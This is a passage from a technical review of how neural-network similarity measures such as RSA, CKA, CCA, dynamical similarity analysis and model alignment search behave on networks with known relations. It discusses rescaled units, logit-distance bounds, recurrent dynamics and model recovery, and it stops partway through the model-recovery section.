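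In one demonstration, a network learns where items belong in a tree of categories. Each input is a random vector that identifies an item, and the target lists the branches the item falls under. Braun, Grant and Saxe found a general solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. This network solves the task perfectly, but the clear structure in its similarity matrix is that of the elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are closer in the tree have more similar activations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities between activations reflect both the tree and chance similarities between the random input vectors.

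They also let networks drift at random within each class while continuing to solve the task, and compared the hidden layers along the way. RSA scores that involved a task-agnostic network varied unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not reach perfect similarity even when they computed the same function.

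Over ten such walks, the R² of linear predictivity was on average only slightly higher for networks with the same function than for networks with different functions. It depended more on the class of network. Task-agnostic networks predicted others well because they kept both the relevant and the irrelevant variation in the input, and task-specific networks predicted them poorly because they had dropped the irrelevant variation. A high R² therefore mostly reflected how much of its input the source network had kept, rather than a shared function.

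### What makes a hidden layer task-specific

Since so many hidden layers work equally well, the training error can't explain why trained networks often have sensible ones. Better generalisation can't explain it in this setting either, because the error on new data depends on the product W₂W₁, and every product can come from many different hidden layers.

Requiring tolerance to input noise doesn't determine the hidden layer either. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to each input raises the expected error by σ²/2 · ‖W₂W₁‖², which again depends on the weights only through their product W₂W₁. The solutions most tolerant of input noise are therefore the least-squares solutions, which include task-agnostic ones.

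Noise in the weights is different. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected error is, up to a constant, proportional to

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

Large activations amplify errors in the readout weights, and large readout weights amplify errors in the hidden layer. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the sum of these two effects. In the example with the stretched unit, the mean squared activation is t² + 1 and the squared readout weights sum to 1/t² + 1. If both count equally, the total is 4 at t = 1, 11.1 at t = 3 and 102 at t = 10, so weight noise causes less error in the unstretched network, although the outputs are identical without noise.

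Braun, Grant and Saxe suggest that networks and brains may come to have similar representations because both are under pressure to tolerate noisy parameters, or because training favours small weights. Their theory doesn't cover how training reaches a solution. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) address this in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* for a related model, a deep linear network with an added embedding. They prove that two such networks trained by stochastic gradient descent end up with the same representation, up to rotation, in every pair of layers. This holds even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data, and even though most equally good solutions lack this property. They also identify at least six ways the result can fail. The elephant is therefore a possible hidden layer, but its existence isn't evidence that training would produce anything like it.

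### The same changes in nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks allow fewer changes that leave the outputs exactly the same, but these are still enough to alter a similarity score. The usual nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. One can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also add idle units, or duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.

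Braun, Grant and Saxe trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then changed one network's activations for 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same, but the output scores could change. They could also give a network a similarity matrix unrelated to the task using only changes that kept its outputs identical.

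The results on noise were checked by applying the exact changes to eight trained networks. Rescaled, idle and duplicated units made no difference under input noise, but made the test error rise faster under weight noise. Duplicated units did less harm than rescaled or idle ones because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Altering the input weights along directions that never occur in the training data increased the test error under input noise but did no harm under weight noise. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the test error. These results agree with the linear theory.

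Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough*, applied random rescaling to large image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Each unit's activation was multiplied by a factor drawn evenly from between 0 and 2, with the weights adjusted to keep the function the same. Armenta repeated this 50 times per network and compared the last hidden layer before and after on 25,000 images. The correct score for the first three columns is 1, if the aim is to recover identical functions:

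| Network | Linear CKA | RSA | Distance correlation | Linear CKA with an untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

None of the measures gives exactly 1, as their invariances imply. CKA between two of these architectures is only 0.36 to 0.54, so a network is still far closer to its rescaled copy than to any other network. Rescaling by such factors would hardly change a ranking of architectures, but it could easily hide the differences between seeds, which are often as small as the errors from rescaling. The choice of factors is arbitrary, and a wider range would lower the scores. CCA and PWCCA would give exactly 1, as Armenta notes, but SVCCA would not, because rescaling changes which directions it discards.

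### Do hard tasks remove the freedom?

Yamins and Nayebi would object that these examples depend on redundant units, either idle or duplicated, while their theorems concern networks without redundancy that solve hard tasks. Besides the result on adjacent layers, they prove that a linear match at the last layer alone spreads backwards through such networks, layer by layer, until individual units match. The proof uses the nonlinear function. If two hidden layers could not be mapped onto each other linearly, that function would make the mismatch worse, and the networks' outputs would eventually differ. Exceptions exist, but they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

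This argument depends on a nonlinear step, so it doesn't apply to the linear networks with the elephant. It also doesn't address the stretched unit, because in ReLU networks the theorem matches units only up to rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi accept this. Their correction for scaling and duplication splits a similarity matrix into a core, which the task determines, and a remainder. They show that the remainder can dominate the raw RSA score of two networks with the same function.

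The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often trained networks are close to minimal, which they leave open. CCN's *Keynote & Tutorial* (2026), from a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, lists the idea that functional equivalence implies representational alignment as one of the assumptions that network theory challenges. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) offers some evidence from training networks one after another on the same task, with a penalty on each if earlier networks' activity could linearly predict its own. The later networks solved the task with different geometry and dynamics. But this took an explicit penalty, and the tasks were standard ones from neuroscience, which may not be hard enough for the theorems to apply.

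### When the outputs are only nearly the same

Independently trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, so an exact theorem says little about them unless it also holds approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for classifiers and language models that compute a score, or logit, for each label:

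logit of label y for input x = f(x) · g(y)

Here f(x) is the last hidden layer and g(y) is the label's weight vector. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Earlier work showed that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear map, so their mean CCA is 1. The theorem requires the hidden activations and the differences between label vectors to span the whole hidden space. This excludes idle units, because every label gives an idle unit zero weight. It also requires more labels than hidden dimensions, which language models usually have but image classifiers often don't.

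Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have dissimilar hidden layers even when their outputs are nearly equal as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual way to compare two probability distributions. In one such pair, the first model's label vectors lie in a plane, and the activations for each label cluster around its vector. The second model has the same vectors and clusters but assigns them to the labels in a different order, so each label has new neighbours. As the vectors get longer, both models put nearly all the probability on the same label, and the divergence approaches zero. In their simulation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length grew from 3 to 18, while mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

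The two models' outputs still differ, but only in how they rank the unlikely labels. For a truck, one model might rank "ship" a distant second, and the other "horse". KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so these differences barely affect it, but the hidden layer has to encode them.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one network, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but mean CCA was only 0.55. This shows that networks can perform almost equally well with different representations. It is weaker evidence that networks with nearly equal outputs can differ in this way, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, almost as large as their losses. The last hidden layer also had only two dimensions, which leaves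 each of the ten clusters few possible neighbours, so their order matters far more than it would in a layer of ordinary width.

### A distance on logits that does bound dissimilarity

The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaces KL divergence with the distance between logits. Each model's logits are first shifted to have mean zero, and the distance d is the root mean square difference between the two sets. If the hidden layer has m dimensions, then

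mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (m · μ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along their m-th strongest direction. With ten dimensions, μ = 1 and d² = 0.5, mean CCA must be at least 0.95. If some hidden dimension barely affects the logits, μ is tiny and the bound becomes useless, which is reasonable because the outputs then reveal little about that dimension.

KL divergence can also give a bound if no label's probability falls below some value τ, but converting it to a squared logit distance multiplies it by 4(ln τ)²/τ. With 100 classes, τ can't exceed 0.01, so the factor is at least about 8,500. It is usually much larger because confident models assign tiny probabilities to most labels.

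This matters for ReSi's test based on differences in output, because Nielsen and colleagues show that Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on τ in essentially the same way. Two networks can therefore be close by ReSi's standard and have last layers that are not linearly related. A measure that correctly gave such a pair a low similarity would score worse on the test. Logit distance would be a sounder basis for the test, but only for measures with the invariances of CCA. CKA lacks these invariances, and it is 0.78 for the pair (a, b) and (3a, b), even though their logit distance is zero.

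Nielsen and colleagues also tested the idea by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher. Some students minimised KL divergence and others minimised a logit distance, either squared or absolute:

| Dataset | Student's objective | Accuracy | Mean CCA with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 7 classes | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 1.00 |
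| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |

On a third dataset, of generated bird pictures, the teacher's hidden layer also encoded attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could recover these attributes from the students trained on absolute logit distance, with accuracy 17 points lower than from the teacher. Its accuracy was barely above chance for the students trained on KL divergence.

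On the synthetic data and the bird data, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from poorer optimisation of the KL-trained students rather than from the choice of distance.

These guarantees cover only the last hidden layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends approximate results of this kind to inner layers in models including next-token predictors and supervised classifiers. Representations at those layers can still differ by a rigid transformation, which does not change CKA or Procrustes scores.

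### Symmetric inputs

In the cases so far, arbitrary changes to the weights changed the hidden layer. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth consider a more natural source of variation, a symmetry in the inputs. If every orientation of a line is equally common, a network needs units that cover all orientations, but the first unit can be tuned to any of them.

The simplest example has inputs on a circle and four ReLU units whose preferred directions are 90° apart. The whole set can be rotated by an angle φ. Each pair of opposite units gives one coordinate of the input, with one unit responding to positive values and the other to negative values. The four units therefore determine the input exactly for any φ, and a readout rotated by φ recovers it.

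For four test inputs that are also 90° apart, the inner product between the activations for neighbouring inputs is

sin φ · cos φ

At φ = 0, each input activates one unit and the inner product is 0. At φ = 45°, each input activates two units equally and the inner product is 0.5. Turning the preferred directions therefore changes the angles between activations, unlike rotating the hidden layer. Linear CKA between these two networks on the four inputs is 2/√6, or about 0.82, although neither network is better at any task that treats all directions alike.

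The choice of φ matters less with more units. If each unit still responds to half the circle, changing φ can change the cosine similarity between two inputs by up to 0.5 with four units, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But φ can still matter in a large layer. In one run with noisy training, 15 units clustered around only four directions, and a penalty on activity could leave only four units active.

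Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated copies of a single handwritten Japanese character. They estimated each network's φ from the orientations its units preferred. Among networks with 15 active units, CKA between two networks fell as their difference in φ grew, with a correlation of −0.91. Reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with φ (0.03). This is an unusually clean test case because the irrelevant difference arose in ordinary training and could still be measured, but it involves only one image and one symmetry. Photographs rarely have this symmetry because upright objects are more common than tilted ones, and φ matters once a task treats some orientations as special.

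### The same geometry from differently organised units

Rotation invariance also hides some differences. If we replace the units a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, each new unit responds to only two of the four inputs, while each old one responded to all four. Every measure in the first table of this section still scores the two layers as identical, because the new units are a rotation of the old ones.

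Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a difference of this kind by training. They distinguish two ways to plot the same table of activations. In the decoding view, each input is a point and the units are the axes. In the encoding view, each unit is a point and the inputs are the axes, so units with similar responses lie close together. Using MNIST, they trained convolutional networks with an extra objective that pulled units into groups, each specialised in one digit. Ordinary networks served as the baseline, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5 percent. With 20 seeds per condition, the similarity to baseline networks was:

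| Measure | Baseline networks | Networks with grouped units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of the encoding view | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The Gromov–Wasserstein measure compares the distances between points in one set with the distances between points in another, and it doesn't require the points to be matched in advance. It clearly separates the two kinds of network, which the standard measures don't separate at all.

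RSA and CKA ignore by design how a representation is divided among units, which is what the extra objective changed and what the encoding view displays. This result therefore counts less against them than it seems to. But the two kinds of network also performed differently on strongly blurred digits, where the baseline networks averaged 31.8 percent accuracy and the grouped ones 28.2 percent. The grouped networks also used more separate sets of units for different digits. Someone who took a CKA of 0.976 to mean that the networks worked in the same way would have missed both differences. The difference in accuracy is small, however, and appears only on inputs unlike those used for the comparison.

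### What could be read out and what is read out

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The paper's definitions make this result consistent with the earlier examples of networks that are similar in representation or function but not both.

They call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the correct answer once the other is known. They call them representationally similar if the same is true of information about the input. When the correct answer is a function of the input, two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer, so representational similarity implies functional similarity on every such task. By the same reasoning, functional similarity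 on a detailed task implies functional similarity on any coarser version of it. A second version of the theorem limits how the information may be extracted, for example to linear maps.

By this definition, (a, b) and (3a, b) are equivalent if linear maps are allowed, but not if only rotations and overall scaling are allowed. If two networks both have the hidden units (a, b), and one outputs a while the other outputs b, they are functionally similar on both tasks, because a suitable readout could extract either answer from either network. Braun, Grant and Saxe would say that these networks have different functions, because they consider what each network's own readout does. Almudévar and Ortega state that their definition assumes a perfect readout and doesn't require the networks' actual predictions to agree.

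The guarantee also applies only to perfect similarity. In the first example of this reference, the network with the single unit 3a had a CKA of 0.99 with the network (3a, b), yet it contained no information about b. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers by stitching, which passes one network's activations through a small trained map into the later layers of another network. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the stitched network kept at least 95 percent of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity could be stitched successfully too. The classifiers were all trained on labelled images, and their labels probably depend on strong directions. A task that depends on a weak direction, like b, would be a harder test.

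Stitching is also a flawed standard of functional similarity. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet. The stitching map probably only has to send each cluster to a region that the later layers already assign to the right class. If so, success shows that the classes are separable in the source, but gives little evidence about whether the two networks extracted the same information from their inputs.

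### The ground truth in each construction

The constructions fix different facts about a pair of networks, and a measure can be right about one and wrong about another:

| Construction | What is known about the pair | What a correct measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled or idle units | Outputs are identical for every input | Give a perfect score, if it is meant to track function |
| Small logit distance | Last layers are nearly equal up to a linear map | Give a high score, if it ignores linear maps |
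| Small KL divergence | The probable labels agree | Nothing follows |
| Turned preferred directions | Performance on symmetric tasks is equal, and the angle between the networks is known | Ignore the angle to track function, or follow it to track geometry |
| Grouped units | Accuracy is similar, but units have different roles | Separate the groups, if it is meant to track units |
| Successful stitching | One network's later layers can use the other's activations | Nothing follows about geometry |

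Pairs with identical outputs can expose a measure that reports a difference between networks computing the same function, but a measure that gave every pair a score of 1 would also pass. These pairs need to be combined with pairs known to differ, as Armenta did with untrained networks. Even this combination doesn't help when two networks differ only in the readout, because their hidden layers are the same and only a measure that includes the readout can detect the difference.

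## Recurrent networks trained on tasks with known parts

The hidden layers compared so far produced one row of activations for each input. A recurrent neural network (RNN) receives its input one step at a time, and its hidden activity at each step depends on the new input and its previous activity. One trial therefore produces a trajectory, a path through the space of possible activity, and much of the computation lies in the rule that determines how activity changes from one step to the next. For example, a network can store a decision using two attractors (states that nearby activity settles into), one for each answer.

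Researchers can apply CKA or Procrustes to trajectories by treating each time step as a separate row. But shuffling the time steps in the same way for both networks leaves both scores unchanged, so neither score depends on the order of the states.

### How dynamical similarity analysis works

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare the rules of motion instead. Their standard for sameness is conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if a continuous one-to-one relabelling of states turns the trajectories of one into the trajectories of the other. DSA has four steps:

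1. Record each network's activity at regular intervals.
2. Stack the activity at each moment with delayed copies of itself, so that every row holds a stretch of the past.
3. Reduce the stacked rows to a few principal components, rescale these to equal variance, and fit the matrix A that best predicts each state v from the one before it: v(t+1) ≈ A·v(t).
4. Find the rotation C that brings the two networks' matrices closest together, and report the distance that remains:

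DSA(A₁, A₂) = min over rotations C of ‖A₁ − C·A₂·C⁻¹‖

C appears twice because relabelling the states changes both where a step starts and where it ends. An angular version measures the angle between the aligned matrices, from 0 to π. Using a single matrix for a nonlinear network is based on Koopman operator theory, which describes any such system by an exactly linear rule acting on infinitely many functions of its state. The delayed copies are a finite substitute for those functions.

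Suppose a network's activity moves around a circle by 10° per step, and the experimenter records only one coordinate, x. The current value doesn't determine the next one, because x takes the same value on the way up and on the way down. Adding one delayed copy of x makes the prediction exact: x(t+1) = 1.97·x(t) − x(t−1). In the rescaled coordinates, A is a rotation by 10°. For a network that moves 20° per step, A is a rotation by 20°, so the angular distance between the two is 10°, or 0.17 radians. A network that goes around an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, in step with the first network, has a DSA distance of 0 from it, but linear CKA between the circle and the ellipse is only 0.78, as it was for networks X and Y.

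Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on systems with known dynamics. They trained 240 RNNs of four architectures to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels, a task that such networks are known to solve with eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes grouped the networks by architecture, while the DSA distances were all close to zero. For the opposite case, they took three models of decision-making with different attractors and tuned the inputs until the average trajectories matched. DSA distinguished the three models almost perfectly, but Procrustes did not. The comparison favored DSA, though, because DSA received the noisy single trials while Procrustes received only the averages, which the tuning had made identical.

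They also used a ring attractor, a network whose activity travels around a closed loop, as in the brain's system for tracking head direction. Warping the ring hardly changed the DSA distance, which stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. Cutting the ring turns it into a line, and the distance between a ring and a line was almost π/2. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, repeated both tests and got the same pattern from DSA and three faster versions of it, but not from Procrustes. Removing any units breaks the ring, but DSA began to score the broken ring as a ring once the gap narrowed to about a tenth of the reach of a unit's connections in the original test, and about three tenths in the repeat.

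### Attractors and noise in known proportions

The developers of a similarity measure chose all of these cases. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues built two more test beds to compare DSA with CKA and Procrustes in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (2024).

The simpler one mixes trajectories of the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions settle at a point or circle chaotically around two points, depending on a setting. To test sensitivity to noise, Guilhot and colleagues added two samples of noise to the same trajectory and compared the two noisy copies. They then halved the noise twice. The distance from a good measure should barely change, since the underlying dynamics are the same. To test mixtures, they added a second attractor to one of the two copies and reduced its share in equal steps. The distance should then fall in a straight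 line, which they checked with the R² of a linear fit.

| | DSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in distance as noise falls (1,400 comparisons; lower is better) | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Linearity as the second attractor fades (8,400 comparisons; higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Guilhot and colleagues call DSA's advantage very slight, and even that may overstate it. The mixtures have only three levels, and a straight line fits three points easily. A distance that fell from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0 would be far from linear but still have an R² of 0.92. A constant score would also pass the noise test, and DSA stayed furthest from zero when the two copies were nearly identical.

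DSA also has settings that CKA and Procrustes lack, and Guilhot and colleagues searched for the values that did best on this same test. They used 33 delays spaced six time steps apart, so each stacked row covers more than 190 of the 200 time steps in a trajectory, which is nearly the whole path. They found that other settings changed the numbers but not the qualitative results. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) also names the choice of delay as a practical difficulty with DSA.

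### Pretraining on some of the parts

The second test bed uses trained networks. In the compound task, a network watches two noisy signals, waits, and then reports which was lower on average. This combines parts of three simpler tasks: report the higher signal at once, report the lower signal at once, and report the higher signal after a delay. Driscoll and colleagues found in 2024 that RNNs solve such a compound task by combining the dynamics they use for its parts, and that networks pretrained on more of the parts did better on the compound task.

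Guilhot and colleagues derived an expected order from these findings. They trained 72 networks for each condition, one for each combination of two architectures, three activation functions, two sizes, two learning rates and three batch sizes. The reference networks learned the compound task with no restrictions. For most of the others, the researchers froze the recurrent weights after pretraining, so only the input weights could adapt to the compound task. A network that lacked some of the necessary dynamics after pretraining could no longer gain them through changes to its recurrent weights.

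Each comparison pairs two networks with the same architecture and training settings. The last column gives the p-value for whether each group's DSA distances to the reference networks differ from those of the fully pretrained group.

| Group | Pretrained on | Weights that learn the compound task | Expected distance from the reference | p-value (DSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining | All three subtasks | Input only | Smallest | – |
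| Full pretraining, unfrozen | All three subtasks | All | Smallest | 0.15 |
| Partial pretraining | Some subtasks | Input only | Middling | 0.016 |
| No pretraining, frozen | None | Input only | No prediction | 0.0003 |
| Untrained | None | None | Largest | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

DSA put the groups in the expected order. The order was the same when the fully pretrained networks were the reference, with median distances of 0.27 to the unrestricted networks, 0.34 to the partially pretrained ones and 0.60 to the untrained ones. CKA and Procrustes found no significant differences (all p-values were above 0.7). One sentence in the paper lists "DSA and CKA" as the measures that fail to identify meaningful differences, but the paper's figures and tables show that Procrustes and CKA failed.

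### Does the order show shared parts?

Shared parts would produce this order, but so would differences in the amount of relevant training. Untrained networks have random recurrent weights, partially pretrained networks have had some training in comparing signals, and fully pretrained networks have had more. A group pretrained on an equal number of unrelated tasks would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment doesn't include one.

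DSA distinguished no overlap, partial overlap and full overlap in training, but it did not grade the partial cases. If it were detecting the parts, a network trained on two of the three subtasks should have been closer to the reference than a network trained on one. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that the dynamics may develop in blocks instead of gradually. Another possible reason is that they analysed activity only while the signals were on. Two of the subtasks differ only in whether there is a delay, and networks use memory mostly after the signals end.

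The expected order is also less certain than a relation fixed by construction. Driscoll and colleagues established it by locating fixed points, states at which activity stops changing, in their own networks, but Guilhot and colleagues report no such analysis of theirs. They analyzed only networks that learned the compound task to 99 percent accuracy, so the partially pretrained networks had found some way to do the whole task without having been pretrained on all its parts. For plain RNNs alone, DSA did not significantly distinguish partial from full pretraining (p = 0.22). For the other architecture, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has learned gates that control how much past activity it keeps, the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.046).

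CKA and Procrustes detect more than the main comparison suggests. When Guilhot and colleagues compared every pair of training schedules, the share of tasks that two networks had in common explained 52 percent of the variance in DSA, 40 percent in Procrustes and 30 percent in CKA. All three distances fell as that share increased.

They also checked whether networks that DSA rates as more alike are closer in accuracy. Over 3,456 pairs, sampled at six stages of training, networks rated more alike tended to be closer in accuracy under DSA, but further apart under CKA and Procrustes. However, the difference in accuracy explained only 12 percent of the variance in DSA, a correlation of about 0.35, and the fitted DSA distance for pairs with equal accuracy was still 0.40. The same networks appear at several stages, so the p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ overstates the evidence.

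The test on Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a state from step to step, shows how much the argument depends on trusting DSA. DSA did not distinguish fully pretrained Mamba networks from untrained ones (p = 0.75), and it placed the partially pretrained group closer to the reference than the fully pretrained group. CKA and Procrustes separated the untrained networks very clearly. Guilhot and colleagues conclude that Mamba may solve these tasks without changing its recurrent dynamics much, with most of the learning happening in its output layers. That may be right, and they say it needs confirmation. But this conclusion treats DSA's failure to separate the training groups as a finding about the architecture, although the same failure counted against CKA and Procrustes in the RNNs.

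### Equivalent systems with large DSA distances

Later tests used simulated systems, whose relations are known with certainty. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, tested whether DSA recognises conjugate systems. They took a system in which a number moves a fixed fraction of the way towards ½ at every step, and relabelled its states with a smooth, wavy function. The original and relabelled systems are conjugate by construction, so the distance between them should be 0. As the waves grew, the DSA distance (scaled for matrix size) rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8.

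The cause is the restriction to rotations in step 4. A relabelling that squeezes some regions of the state space and stretches others usually corresponds to a matrix that isn't a rotation, so DSA can't find the right alignment. The opposite error is also possible. Godara and colleagues describe two systems, one built from random sequences of two symbols and the other from random sequences of three, that match perfectly under a generalised rotation although no relabelling connects them.

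Guilhot and colleagues' own method searches only over alignments that come from an actual relabelling, and its distance never rose above about 0.08 in the test with the wavy function. But it had a large advantage because they gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one, and in practice nobody would know that family. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) describes a method that instead learns a smooth, invertible relabelling while aligning the two rules of motion directly. Guilhot and colleagues name an earlier version of it as a candidate for their test.

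The results of Godara and colleagues seem to contradict the ring test, where the warping did not affect DSA. The results probably differ because the ring was an easy case. Activity went around it at a nearly constant speed, and the warping affected all positions alike. The warping therefore changed the shape of each unit's wave but not its period. A change in shape affects the strengths of the components but not how they rotate, and step 3 removes differences in strength.

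DSA may not find the right alignment even when that alignment is a rotation. Behrad and colleagues generated pairs of matrices that were exact rotations of each other and counted how often each search procedure reached a distance below 0.001. One of their new procedures reached this threshold clearly more often than the original. A DSA distance above zero can therefore come from an incomplete search as well as from a real difference.

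Inputs cause another problem, which is directly relevant to the pretraining test. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) combined two recurrent matrices with two input matrices to make four simulated systems, and ran each with several inputs. They measured how cleanly the distances grouped systems with the same recurrent matrix, on a scale where 1 is best. In a sample run, DSA scored 0.60. Including the known inputs in the fit raised the score to 0.68, and a method that also allowed for unobserved units reached 0.94. The pattern held over 100 runs.

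Guilhot and colleagues recorded their networks while the signals were on, and the frozen groups adapted to the compound task only by changing their input weights. The DSA distances therefore combine differences in recurrent dynamics, which the expected order concerns, with differences in how the input drives the network. Running InputDSA on the same networks could separate the two.

### Swapping activity between counting networks

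All these measures observe activity without changing it. *Model Alignment Search* (MAS; Grant, 2025) instead compares networks by moving activity from one into another and checking what the second network does next. Stitching also does this, but MAS exchanges only part of the activity and has to work in both directions.

The networks learned to count. In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a signal, and must produce the same number of response tokens before stopping. Variants require the count modulo 4 or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. All the networks were more than 99.99 percent accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not distinguish them.

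For each network, MAS learns a rotation of the hidden layer (with an overall scale) that gathers the information driving behaviour into a few coordinates. To perform a swap at a chosen moment, the experimenter rotates the activity of both networks, copies those coordinates from the source into the target, rotates the target's activity back and lets the network continue. If the source had counted five objects and the target two, the target should now produce five responses. Training adjusts the rotations to make swaps work as well as possible between the networks in both directions, and between different trials of the same network. The score is the accuracy on new swaps between the networks in the less accurate direction.

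This approach handles the idle units that made every activation-based measure fail in the previous section, because it can leave activity that doesn't affect behaviour in place. Stitching is more lenient, because it replaces the target's whole state and can draw on source activity that the source never uses. Between two GRUs, stitching worked almost perfectly with a two-dimensional map, while MAS needed at least four dimensions.

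Grant reports two cases on the main task where RSA and swaps disagree. One is the first layer of GRUs trained from different seeds, where RSA was low although swaps worked well. This is weak evidence about RSA in general, because replacing the rank correlation with an ordinary one brought the score close to its maximum.

The comparison of GRUs with small Transformers is more informative. RSA and CKA gave their hidden layers fairly high scores, but swaps between them mostly failed. Earlier work explains these failures by showing that a GRU carries a running count from step to step, whereas these Transformers recount from the earlier tokens at every step. Changing a Transformer's hidden state at one step therefore doesn't change the count it uses later. Both layers may well encode the count in a similar arrangement, in which case the RSA score reflects their geometry accurately. But RSA doesn't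 measure whether a network relies on that state later, which is the main difference between the two ways of counting.

MAS can also test one part of a computation at a time. Grant first showed that each GRU trained on the main, modulo or rounding task has a number variable that can be swapped between trials of the same network. Swapping that variable between GRUs trained on different tasks worked less well, which suggests that the form of the number code depends on how the network must use the number. Another experiment used versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to produce either toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but swaps between two non-toxic models did not work significantly better than those between mixed pairs.

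A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. The search for rotations may have missed a good alignment, or the right alignment may not be a rotation, as when one network stretches a single unit. A successful swap isn't conclusive either, since Grant acknowledges that it may carry over activity that the source doesn't use. The main counting comparisons also use very few networks, with two seeds per task and two more for comparisons within a type.

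Experimenters can usually read neural activity in a brain but not write to it. Grant simulated this by treating one network as read-only. During training, the result of each swap into that network had to resemble a recorded state that went with the desired behaviour. This version transferred behaviour into the read-only network better than stitching did, but Grant could check that only by intervening on the network, which in a real brain would require stimulating neurons.

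## Picking out a known model from a set of candidates

Researchers often compare several networks with brain recordings and take the one that best predicts the recordings as the best model. Model recovery tests how reliable that choice is. The researcher replaces the brain with a known network, records its activity or simulates its responses, and scores every candidate against these data. If the candidates include the network that generated the data, that network should score highest. Repeating the test with each candidate as the generator gives a recovery rate. With 20 candidates, guessing would be right 5 percent of the time.

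Tests that order groups of models, such as ReSi's, assume that the members of a group have similar internal representations. Model recovery doesn't need this assumption if the model that generated the data is among the candidates. It also tests the whole procedure, including the images, the noise in the data and any fitting. But a recovery rate measures only how often the method ranks the correct model first, not whether it ranks the wrong candidates sensibly.

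### Known networks in place of brain recordings

On Brain-Score, networks with very different designs predict recordings from the macaque visual cortex almost equally well. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found that the scores for three of the four visual areas had standard deviations of only about 0.02 across networks. Either the networks are equally good models of these areas, or the method can't tell them apart.

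To find out, they replaced the recordings with activations from six known networks. Three were convolutional (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18). The others were CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, a vision Transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which applies fully connected layers to patches of the image. The candidates had the same six architectures. The candidate with the target's architecture had a different seed, except for MLP-Mixer, where it had the same weights as the target. Each comparison used 3,000 units from a target layer and, in the main test, 3,200 images of synthetic objects. The activations had no noise, so the conditions were much better than in any real recording.

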